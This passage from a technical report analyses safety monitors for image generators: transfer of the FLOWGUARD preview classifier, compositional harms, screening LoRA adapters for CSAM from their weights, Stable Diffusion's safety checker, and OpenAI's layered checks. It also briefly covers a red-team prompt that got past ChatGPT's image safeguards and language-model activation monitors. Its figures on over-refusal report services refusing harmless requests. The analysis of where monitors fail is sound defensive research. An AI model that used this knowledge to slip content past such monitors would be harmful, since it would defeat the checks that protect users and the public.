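To calculate the last column, let h be the share of pictures that are harmful, R the true-positive rate, P the precision and A the accuracy. Every correct flag comes with 1/P − 1 wrong ones on average, so false alarms make up hR(1/P − 1) of all pictures. Adding the missed harmful pictures gives the total error:

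1 − A = h(1 − R) + hR(1/P − 1).

For Qwen-Image, A is 0.829, so 0.171 = h(0.129 + 0.111) and h = 0.71. False alarms therefore make up 0.111 × 0.71 = 0.079 of all pictures. Dividing this by the harmless share, 0.29, gives a false-positive rate of about 0.28.

FLOWGUARD had a high true-positive rate on Qwen-Image, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless pictures, a higher rate than on any generator it had trained on. Its precision stayed high only because 71% of the test pictures were harmful. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it missed a third of the harmful pictures but raised few false alarms, so a lower threshold would probably catch some of those it missed. It transferred better to Z-Image than to SDXL by every measure in the table.

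An operator who moves FLOWGUARD to a new generator should therefore label some of that generator's pictures and reset the threshold. This applies even if the new generator is closely related to one used in training. Stable Diffusion 3 was in the training set, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the lowest true-positive rate.

Output classifiers, which check finished pictures, don't need a converter for each generator, but they can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar styles. Yang and colleagues didn't compare FLOWGUARD with an output classifier on the four new generators, so it isn't known which would lose more accuracy.

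### Harmless elements that are harmful together

A syringe or white powder alone is harmless in a picture, but together they suggest drug use. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, collected 51 such pairs and about 20,000 prompts. They count a picture as a failure only if it shows both elements and conveys the harmful meaning, because a weak generator may seem safe by leaving one out. FLUX.1 followed these prompts 99% of the time, and its defence rate was only 1.6%. Generators that followed prompts more closely tended to fail more often.

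Zhang and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence. Safety filters missed many of the harmful combinations. Detectors fine-tuned on some pairs did worse on new pairs. Concept erasure gave only local protection and could damage harmless concepts.

A monitor that scores pictures along one direction has a basic difficulty with such pairs. Suppose that each element adds its own fixed amount to the score, and that the monitor flags any total above a threshold t. It has to handle four pictures:

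- a syringe and white powder, which suggest drug use (flag)
- milk and a banana, which Zhang and colleagues list as a sexual innuendo (flag)
- a syringe and milk, for feeding a kitten (pass)
- white powder and a banana, for baking a cake (pass)

Flagging the first two requires syringe + powder > t and milk + banana > t, so the four amounts must add up to more than 2t. But passing the last two requires syringe + milk ≤ t and powder + banana ≤ t, so they must also add up to no more than 2t. No choice of amounts satisfies both conditions.

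Using a separate direction for each pair avoids the contradiction, but 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs, and nobody can list all the harmful ones in advance. The direction for a single concept may also differ between photographs and drawings, as it does for some concepts in vision encoders.

The argument assumes that the activations only add up the separate elements. A later layer might combine them into a direction for drug use itself, which a linear probe could read. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could by training a probe on some pairs and testing it on others made from the same elements.

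Some relations also depend on how objects are arranged. Two pictures can contain the same child, knife and bread, but in one the knife is cutting the bread and in the other it is pointed at the child. CSTI summarises each channel over the whole picture, so it may lose this difference. Wukong keeps some information about position, but neither paper reports a test on pictures that differ only in arrangement.

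An output classifier receives the whole arrangement but must still interpret it. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests a related case, in which several harmless pictures become harmful as a set. With the pictures joined into one image, moderation services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught 10% to 30% of the harmful sets, while general vision-language models caught 32% to 71%. Better general understanding seems to help, since the best of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught more than twice as many harmful sets as Tencent's service and flagged fewer harmless ones (10% compared with 17%).

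If a user generates the pictures one at a time, any monitor that checks each run separately has no access to the other pictures, whether it is an internal monitor or an output classifier. The operator would need a check that covers the user's whole session.

### Text inside pictures

An otherwise ordinary picture of a T-shirt can have a slur printed on it. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar (2025) found that methods that suppress harmful visual content fail to prevent offensive text and also make harmless text much worse. Kumar released ToxicBench, a benchmark for this problem.

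Preview readers are likely to perform poorly on small text. FLOWGUARD's previews are 128 pixels wide, so letters 40 pixels high in a 1,024-pixel-wide picture shrink to 5 pixels. A filter then removes fine detail. A classifier of the finished picture gets the letters at full size and could use text-recognition software, although one that looks only for nudity or blood will also miss the words. *InGuard*'s results don't measure this problem, because its labelling rules ignore text in the picture and would count a detected slur as a false alarm.

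### False claims and real people

In other cases, the finished picture doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge it. For *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 false claims on subjects such as elections, health and disasters, and requested images of each in ten formats, including newspaper pages, phone alerts and textbook pages. They counted a request as successful if the picture conveyed the claim accurately and completely. The table gives the share of requests that failed with no added defence, with Stable Diffusion's image checker, and with an instruction to check the claim before drawing.

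| Generator | No added defence | Image checker | Claim check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 23.0% | 7.9% | 76.2% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 44.2% | 30.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 10.6% | 10.9% | 35.7% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 26.8% | 27.6% | 68.4% |

For the first two generators, the defence test must have used different requests or a different way of counting, because adding a checker can't make more requests succeed. For the other two, the failure rate hardly changed. The image checker therefore appears to have stopped almost nothing, which is expected because it looks for nudity.

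Ye and colleagues did not test an internal monitor, but there is little reason to expect one that reads the denoiser to do better. A notice that a polling station has closed may be true one day and false the next, and the generator would draw it the same way on both days, so the facts have to come from somewhere other than the denoiser. When asked directly, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 recognised every false claim in the benchmark, while Grok Imagen 2.0 recognised 58% and Seedream 5.0 Flash 46%. This probably explains why the claim check worked best on the first two. Even those two would need an outside source for events after their training.

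Consent raises the same difficulty, because a portrait of a real person may be acceptable if that person agreed to it and harmful otherwise, and the two pictures can be identical. None of these benchmarks records whether the person agreed. OVERT's two privacy categories come closest, but their results mainly show how bluntly some services handle privacy. The web version of DALL·E 3 refused 88% of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its image checker refused none.

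A monitor could still alert the operator that a request involves a particular person. Tian and colleagues' erasure of 50 celebrities suggests that a text encoder's features can identify famous names, and a face recogniser can identify famous people in finished pictures. The service would have to keep its own record of whether that person agreed, and for someone who isn't famous, it would first need a name or a reference photograph to match.

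## Screening model add-ons without generating images

Prompt filters, internal monitors and output classifiers all check one request at a time. A website that hosts models for download has no requests to check, because users generate pictures later on their own computers, so it has to judge the model file itself. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the site can't generate test pictures, so an output classifier has nothing to examine. Two studies from 2026 classify model files from activations or weights alone. Neither tested whether a screen trained only on lawful examples would catch files that produce CSAM.

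### LoRA adapters and the sites that host them

People often share specialised image models as *LoRA adapters* (short for low-rank adaptation). An adapter leaves each weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and adds a small update:

W_new = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA.

If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it holds 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 16, B is 1,280 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,280, so together they hold only 40,960. The add-on therefore takes little compute to train, and its file is small enough to share easily.

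Most adapters teach a style, a character or a person's likeness, but some offenders train them to produce CSAM. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US clearinghouse for CSAM reports received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (Zewe, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at more than 1.5 million. These figures don't measure how many adapters were trained to produce CSAM.

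Hosting sites can't rely on the descriptions that come with adapters. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, surveyed 63,288 adapters on one large platform. Only 21% contained a detailed record of their training, and another 45% gave little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders also write the descriptions themselves and can lie to hide what an adapter does.

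### Why sites can't generate test pictures

Auditors usually test a model by prompting it and classifying the results. OpenAI (2026) describes a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but it needs a finished image, and generating CSAM is illegal in the United States whatever the purpose. UK law also prohibited this, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, so developers had to use indirect tests.

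The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a model adapted to produce such images. Ministers can permit chosen organisations to hold these models for testing, according to a government factsheet from May 2026. In late August, the official text of the Act still marked the offence as not yet in force. A host that unknowingly stores such a model is exempt if it removes the file promptly once it knows, even if it does not screen uploads.

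*What Lurks Within?* (2025) describes an earlier auditing method that also avoids generating images but needs sample pictures of the target concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues rule out this method because using such pictures would be unlawful too.

### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues set three requirements for a screening method:

- It must work from the adapter and base model alone, with no prompts, generated images or human review.
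- It must be cheap enough to run on a large collection, and its summary of each adapter must be small enough to store.
- It must respond to the content an adapter was trained on, not to training settings or quirks of one image collection.

Their method, *Gaussian probing*, runs the adapted model on random noise and records how it responds:

1. Load the adapter into its base model.
2. Draw a set of random starting latents, typically 512 or 1,024.
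3. Run the denoiser on each one for 30 steps, with no prompt.
4. Record the activations of a chosen layer, such as the middle block of the U-Net.
5. Average them over the steps and the starting latents to get one vector for the adapter.
6. Train a linear classifier on the vectors of labelled adapters.

The program never decodes a latent into a picture. With m starting latents and T steps, the vector is

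Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H(t, j),

where H(t, j) is the activation at step t for latent j. For a small update, the change in H is roughly J·ΔW, where J measures how sensitive the activations are to each weight. Weight changes that have no effect on these runs therefore leave the vector unchanged, however large they are.

Screening sometimes required activations from more than one layer. Some adapters change only the text encoder, and adding the encoder's activations raised the share of adult-content adapters detected on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 28 percentage points. FLUX.1-dev has no U-Net, so the researchers used layers from the beginning, middle and end of its transformer.

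Avoiding the decoder may not settle the legal question everywhere, because the latent at the end of a complete run is a compressed picture and a court might treat it the same as a decoded one. Suriyakumar told Zewe that the team never runs the model all the way to the end.

### Tests with lawful content

The researchers first used legal adult pornography as a stand-in for the target. After filtering the adult collections for CSAM, they trained 1,000 adapters on them and another 1,000 on ordinary photographs and art. They varied the rank, learning rate, length of training and other settings at random so that these settings could not reveal an adapter's class. The comparison method used random projection to compress the raw weights of each layer's update to 256 numbers.

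Raw weights and Gaussian probing both separated the two classes almost perfectly in ordinary cross-validation. In tests that held out whole image collections, raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, while Gaussian probing did better on SDXL.

A further test checked whether each method could distinguish two collections of the same class, such as two sets of ordinary photographs. A method that detects only content should do no better than chance. Gaussian probing came close to chance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but the method using raw weights could distinguish the collections. On SDXL, Gaussian probing also picked up some differences between the collections.

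Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that classifiers using raw weights had an advantage because they recognised collections. That doesn't fully follow, because a classifier can't have learned to recognise a collection it never trained on. It may have learned something that several adult collections share, either content or an accident of how people compiled them.

Their test on real uploads gives stronger evidence. Among more than 1,000 SDXL adapters from the hosting site CivitAI, those for adult content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and a higher median learning rate. A classifier that knew only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one using the projected weights. The researchers then rescaled every layer's update to the same size in the test adapters only:

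| Method | AUROC, original adapters | AUROC, rescaled adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Projected raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The raw-weight classifier had relied partly on size. But rescaling also changes how strongly an adapter affects the generator, so the rescaled files may not behave exactly like the originals.

### Results on the real target

Authorised organisations held the CSAM adapters used in the final test, and the researchers never possessed them. The classifier had to distinguish these adapters from about 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adult ones from CivitAI. It was trained on some of the CSAM adapters and tested on others.

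| Generator | CSAM adapters | Detected | Ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | 85% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.21% | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the sample sizes. A screen that catches 85% of such adapters would catch all 18 about one time in 20, since 0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05. This assumes the adapters are independent, and several from the same maker would be weaker evidence. Raw weights did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87.

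Zewe reports these results as "100 percent accuracy", but that figure is only the detection rate. The classifier also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of those may have been trained on CSAM, so the true false-positive rate is unknown.

False alarms are a bigger problem when screening adapters than when classifying pictures. If harmful adapters are rare among uploads, most flagged files will be harmless. A moderator can normally settle a doubtful case by looking at the picture, but here nobody is allowed to generate one. The site would have to rely on the uploader's history and sample images, or pass the file to an authorised organisation.

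### Reading the weights alone

Africa and colleagues compute a feature from an add-on's update ΔW without running the model. They use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits ΔW into simple parts, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one direction to its output. The feature, called u₁, is the output direction of the strongest part.

Suppose an update has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). Each unit of the first input adds (3, 4) to the output, and the second input has no effect. The direction u₁ is (3, 4) divided by its length, or (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the update doubles what it adds but leaves u₁ the same, so rescaling the weights can't affect the detector. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detector is a simple classifier trained on the u₁ vectors of 16 cross-attention matrices, joined into a list of 12,480 numbers.

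The researchers used the apparent age of the people in the training pictures as a stand-in for the target. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and another 657 on subjects such as birds, objects and textures. They also ran Gaussian probing on the same kinds of adapter, using activations from the middle of the U-Net.

| Task, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AUROC, u₁ | AUROC, Gaussian probing |
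|---|---|---|
| Apparent age, three groups | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods on the seven-subject task raised AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each reads something that the other misses.

Gaussian probing takes far more computation than finding u₁. With 1,024 starting latents and 30 steps, it needs 30,720 passes through the denoiser for each adapter, about as many as generating 300 pictures with 50 guided steps each. Computing u₁ takes only linear algebra on an ordinary processor.

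The researchers trained separate detectors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, which achieved AUROCs for age of 0.993, 0.987 and 0.978, respectively. These three model families accounted for about 91% of the adapters in their survey whose base model was known. Each family includes many variants, but the study tested only one from each.

A useful screen must also avoid giving confident answers on files unrelated to its task. Africa and colleagues applied the age detector to 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes and other unrelated subjects. Its highest class probability averaged 0.367, barely above the 0.333 it would give if all three classes were equally likely, and never exceeded 0.7. An SDXL version also gave no confident answers on 627 unrelated adapters. Zero false alarms in 627 files is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%, or 500 in 100,000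 uploads.

Training settings don't explain the results. Classifiers that tried to predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser from u₁ scored between 0.43 and 0.55, close to guessing. The source of the pictures matters more. A detector for birds scored 0.957 when it was trained on adapters made from two picture collections, but 0.77 or 0.85 when it was trained on adapters from one collection and tested on adapters from the other. All the age adapters came from a single face collection, so differences between collections can't explain the high score, but the score could fall for adapters made from other faces.

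The detector also worked when the researchers tied age to a rare trigger word and trained the adapter to look harmless without it. AUROC was 0.83 across the three age groups and 0.96 for children. Africa and colleagues compare the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for AUROC is 0.5. They also report two moderately effective evasion techniques but withhold the details.

### From stand-ins to the real target

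Suriyakumar and colleagues tested Gaussian probing on real CSAM adapters, but with a classifier trained on other CSAM adapters. Africa and colleagues trained their detector only on lawful stand-ins and never tested it on real CSAM adapters. Neither study therefore shows whether a detector trained only on lawful stand-ins can identify real CSAM adapters. A hosting site that can't hold illegal adapters would need such a detector, or one that an authorised organisation has trained for it.

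Apparent age is also only half of the target; the other half is sexual content. An adapter for illustrating children's books might score high for "child" and be harmless, and it would be much harder to tell apart from the target than the 627 unrelated adapters are. Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, and the score for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces, but this gives no evidence about a combination of age and sexual content. Adding a separate detector for adult content would be a natural next step, although every adapter in the main benchmark had learned just one subject, so the benchmark does not test combinations.

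One weakness of the test on real CSAM adapters is that the harmful and harmless files came from different sources. The harmless files came from CivitAI, and the paper doesn't name the source of the harmful ones, to prevent misuse. If the two groups differed in training software or base model version, the classifier could have used that difference to tell them apart. The controlled experiments with adult content make this less likely for Gaussian probing but can't rule it out. An authorised organisation could check by holding out all the adapters from one source at a time.

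### A concept or a trace of training

Both studies label an adapter by what it was trained on, not by what images it can produce. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained some of their controlled adapters for only one step, which probably taught the generator very little. These still counted as adult-content adapters, and the classifier separated the classes almost perfectly, so it may have detected traces of training too weak to affect the images. Zewe writes that the method determines whether a model can produce CSAM, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a claim.

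The evidence that u₁, a direction the adapter adds to the layer's output, represents a concept is somewhat stronger. The matching input direction, which determines when the adapter acts, identified the seven subjects less well (0.822, against 0.979 for u₁ in the same test). An adapter's nearest neighbour by u₁ also had the same kind of subject 90% of the time. But each adapter is trained separately, and a direction shared by bird adapters could be a by-product of training on birds and contribute little to drawing them.

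For lawful subjects, researchers could test this by removing the u₁ part from each layer of a bird adapter and comparing the effect on its pictures with the effect of removing another part of equal strength. Africa and colleagues suggest suppressing a concept through its weights but haven't tried it.

A hosting site could look for harmful adapters by detecting either a concept that the generator needs to draw the content or a trace left by training. The concept would be harder to disguise, because removing it would also spoil the adapter. A trace could disappear when people change their software or methods, so a site that relies on one would have to keep testing its detector on new adapters.

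## What deployed image services use

The safeguards that OpenAI and the makers of Stable Diffusion have described publicly check prompts, uploaded pictures and finished pictures, not the generator's activations.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker is an output classifier that uses concept directions. It encodes the finished picture with CLIP, then compares the resulting vector with a fixed vector for each forbidden concept. It therefore detects concepts in a vision encoder's representations, not the generator's.

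The developers published little about how it works. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* names CLIP as the parent model, but many of its other entries read "More information needed". *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructed the procedure from the public code for version 1.4:

1. CLIP turns the finished picture into a vector.
2. The program compares this vector with a few "special care" concepts. If the picture is close enough to any of them, the program makes the remaining checks stricter.
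3. The program computes the cosine between the picture's vector and each of 17 concept vectors, which CLIP's text encoder produced in advance from short phrases.
4. If any cosine is above that concept's threshold, the user doesn't get the picture.

A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, gives the score for each concept as

score = cos(x, c) − threshold + adjustment,

where x is the picture's vector and c the concept's. The program rounds the score to three decimal places and flags the picture if the result is above zero.

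Suppose x = (3, 4) and c = (12, −5). Their dot product is 36 − 20 = 16 and their lengths are 5 and 13, so the cosine is 16/65 = 0.246. With a threshold of 0.25 and no adjustment, the score is −0.004 and the picture passes. If the picture is also close to a special-care concept and the adjustment is 0.01, the score becomes 0.006 and the program blocks the picture.

Each comparison works like a linear probe on a vector scaled to length one, except that the weights were not fitted on labelled pictures. The method relies on CLIP giving the phrase for a concept nearly the same direction as pictures of it. CLIP's training encourages this, but its directions for some concepts differ between kinds of image, and a single threshold has to work for photographs, paintings and cartoons.

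Checking for 17 concepts also increases false alarms, because a single match blocks the picture. If each comparison wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures and the errors were independent, the checker would block about 16% of harmless pictures (1 − 0.99¹⁷).

The 17 phrases determine what the checker can detect, which is mainly sexual content. An operator could add a concept by adding one vector and one threshold, without retraining CLIP. According to a model card on Hugging Face, the developers set the weight for each concept by hand and hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Hiding them also makes it harder for outsiders to find gaps in the filter's coverage.

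Boykis (2022) describes a harmless picture of dolphins that the checker blocked. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) does not use the checker for image editing because of the checker's high false-positive rate, but considers it suitable for warning users. The checker's 59.0% agreement with human labels, mentioned earlier, does not separate harmful pictures it missed from harmless ones it flagged, so it gives neither a true-positive nor a false-positive rate.

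### Chat refusals, prompt checks and image checks

In ChatGPT, the chat model that receives users' requests can also refuse them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) measured the effect of these refusals on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With only prompt and output blocking, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised these rates to 97.1% and 14.4%. Ordinary users would probably get fewer wrongful refusals than these testers did.

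According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, classifiers first check the request. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to apply its content policies to text and images, then checks everything sent to the generator, as well as the finished picture.

OpenAI tested these layers on 3,112 pictures made from prompts designed to produce forbidden content. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and found by consensus that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of the 685 each layer would have caught by itself. It repeated the test in thinking mode, which lets the system reason and search the web before generating an image. The first two rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's totals.

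| Which check caught the forbidden picture | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 469 | 173 |
| Image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Neither | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

In standard mode, the image check caught 87.3% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%.

The two checks made largely independent mistakes. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 23% of all forbidden pictures and 31% of those that the image check had missed. In thinking mode, the figures were 52% and 54%. This supports pairing a text check with an image check, but the figures cover only forbidden pictures, so the two checks might still raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

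The table also suggests how to evaluate an internal monitor. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 529 pictures, but the image check also caught all but 60 of them. An internal monitor could likewise have a high detection rate and add almost nothing, so it is more useful to measure how many of the 27 remaining pictures it would catch and how many more harmless requests it would block.

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the results in standard mode were safe, but 78% of the pictures were harmless before either check. In thinking mode, 93.3% were harmless before the checks because the model often turns a forbidden request into an acceptable one. The checks caught only 87.5% of the remaining forbidden pictures, possibly because these were less obvious. Forbidden pictures that the checks missed made up 0.87% of all pictures in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode.

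### Results by category

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists similar layers, plus a check that analyses an uploaded picture together with the requested edit. Checking them together matters because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary instruction can combine to produce a harmful picture.

The table gives results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in this release, on another set of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures.

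| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

For sexual content, the service depends almost entirely on blocking. Most wrongdoing prompts gave safe pictures, but this category still had the highest share of unsafe pictures shown, possibly because criminal activity is harder to recognise in a picture than nudity.

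Some of these differences rest on very few pictures. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean that Sunburst showed one unsafe picture and Images 2.0, at 2.07%, showed four. Across all prompts, the rate was 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Sunburst. Neither this difference nor the difference in any single category was statistically significant.

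Rates from different system cards aren't comparable. The 1.64% rate for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.87% rate from OpenAI's April test of the same product in standard mode, so the prompts or the counting method must have changed.

Neither of these cards gives a false-positive rate for harmless requests, which the 2025 evaluation did at least approximate. Without that rate, nobody can compare these safeguards with an internal monitor at the same rate of false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create four billion images a week with its products, so even a monitor that wrongly blocked only 0.1% of them would block four million a week.

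### No public sign of activation monitoring

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't mention reading the image generator's activations. OpenAI could read them without listing it, but we found no public document showing that any commercial image service does. Alibaba researchers proposed *InGuard*, but their paper is not evidence that Alibaba uses it in a product.

One practical reason to prefer checks on text and finished pictures is that they work with any generator. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that accepts text and images and returns a score for each category of harm. A developer who rents an image generator from another company can use such a classifier, but usually has no access to the generator's activations.

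Frequent updates are another obstacle, because most internal monitors have to be retrained for each generator. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 in November.

Some forbidden content also requires a monitor with specialist knowledge. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert found a few accurate enough to be useful. OpenAI then adapted the safety reasoning model's policy to cover such pictures and tested it on 772 of them. It reported results comparable to those of its text monitors but gave no detection rate. A direction for "diagram" or "laboratory" would help little here, because the danger depends on whether the instructions are correct.

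### Detecting child sexual abuse material

Companies rarely publish results for classifiers that look for new CSAM. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) says that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of such classifiers, whose makers disclosed little about them. It welcomes OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish evaluation details for a new classifier, which OpenAI offers free to vetted organisations.

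This classifier takes images as input, including users' uploads, and also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate, based on user-uploaded images, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%. This is a large improvement for reviewers, and it came from a better image classifier alone. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

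Two early users, fal and SafetyKit, also reported results for the classifier. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The 72% is the share of flags that were correct and the 90% is a detection rate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### When several layers fail

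In June 2026, the security company Mindgard found a prompt that made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised pictures. The BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that the prompt didn't specify what the pictures should show. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the results "very gruesome, sometimes sexualised, sometimes both together". OpenAI said it had multiple layers of protection, but the researchers said slightly changed versions of the prompt still produced concerning content.

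This was a test by specialists. It shows that such pictures could get past the safeguards, but not how often they reached ordinary users.

The text checks probably had little to detect in the vague prompt. But the gore was visible in the finished pictures, so an image classifier could in principle have caught it. The output check may have failed to recognise the gore, or its threshold or policy may have allowed it. It's unclear from the BBC's account which happened. If the threshold or policy allowed the gore, an internal monitor enforcing the same rules would have let the pictures through too.

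An activation reader might have detected the gore before the pictures were finished, but nobody tested one on this prompt. The case therefore supports checking more than the user's words, but it doesn't favour an internal monitor over a better output classifier.

### Activation monitors for language models

Developers of language models do use monitors that read activations. Anthropic runs some in production, based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the main reason for developing these monitors. As models improve, they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their written reasoning and answers may miss problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.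 But Anthropic's interpretability team does not consider the activation monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

This reason applies less well to most image monitoring, because a language model can have a harmful aim that doesn't appear in its answer, while nudity or blood has to appear in the picture to count as a violation. It applies better to the language model that reasons about a request in ChatGPT's thinking mode. That model's activations might indicate why it chose to draw something, such as a realistic notice with a false polling date, when the picture alone looks harmless.
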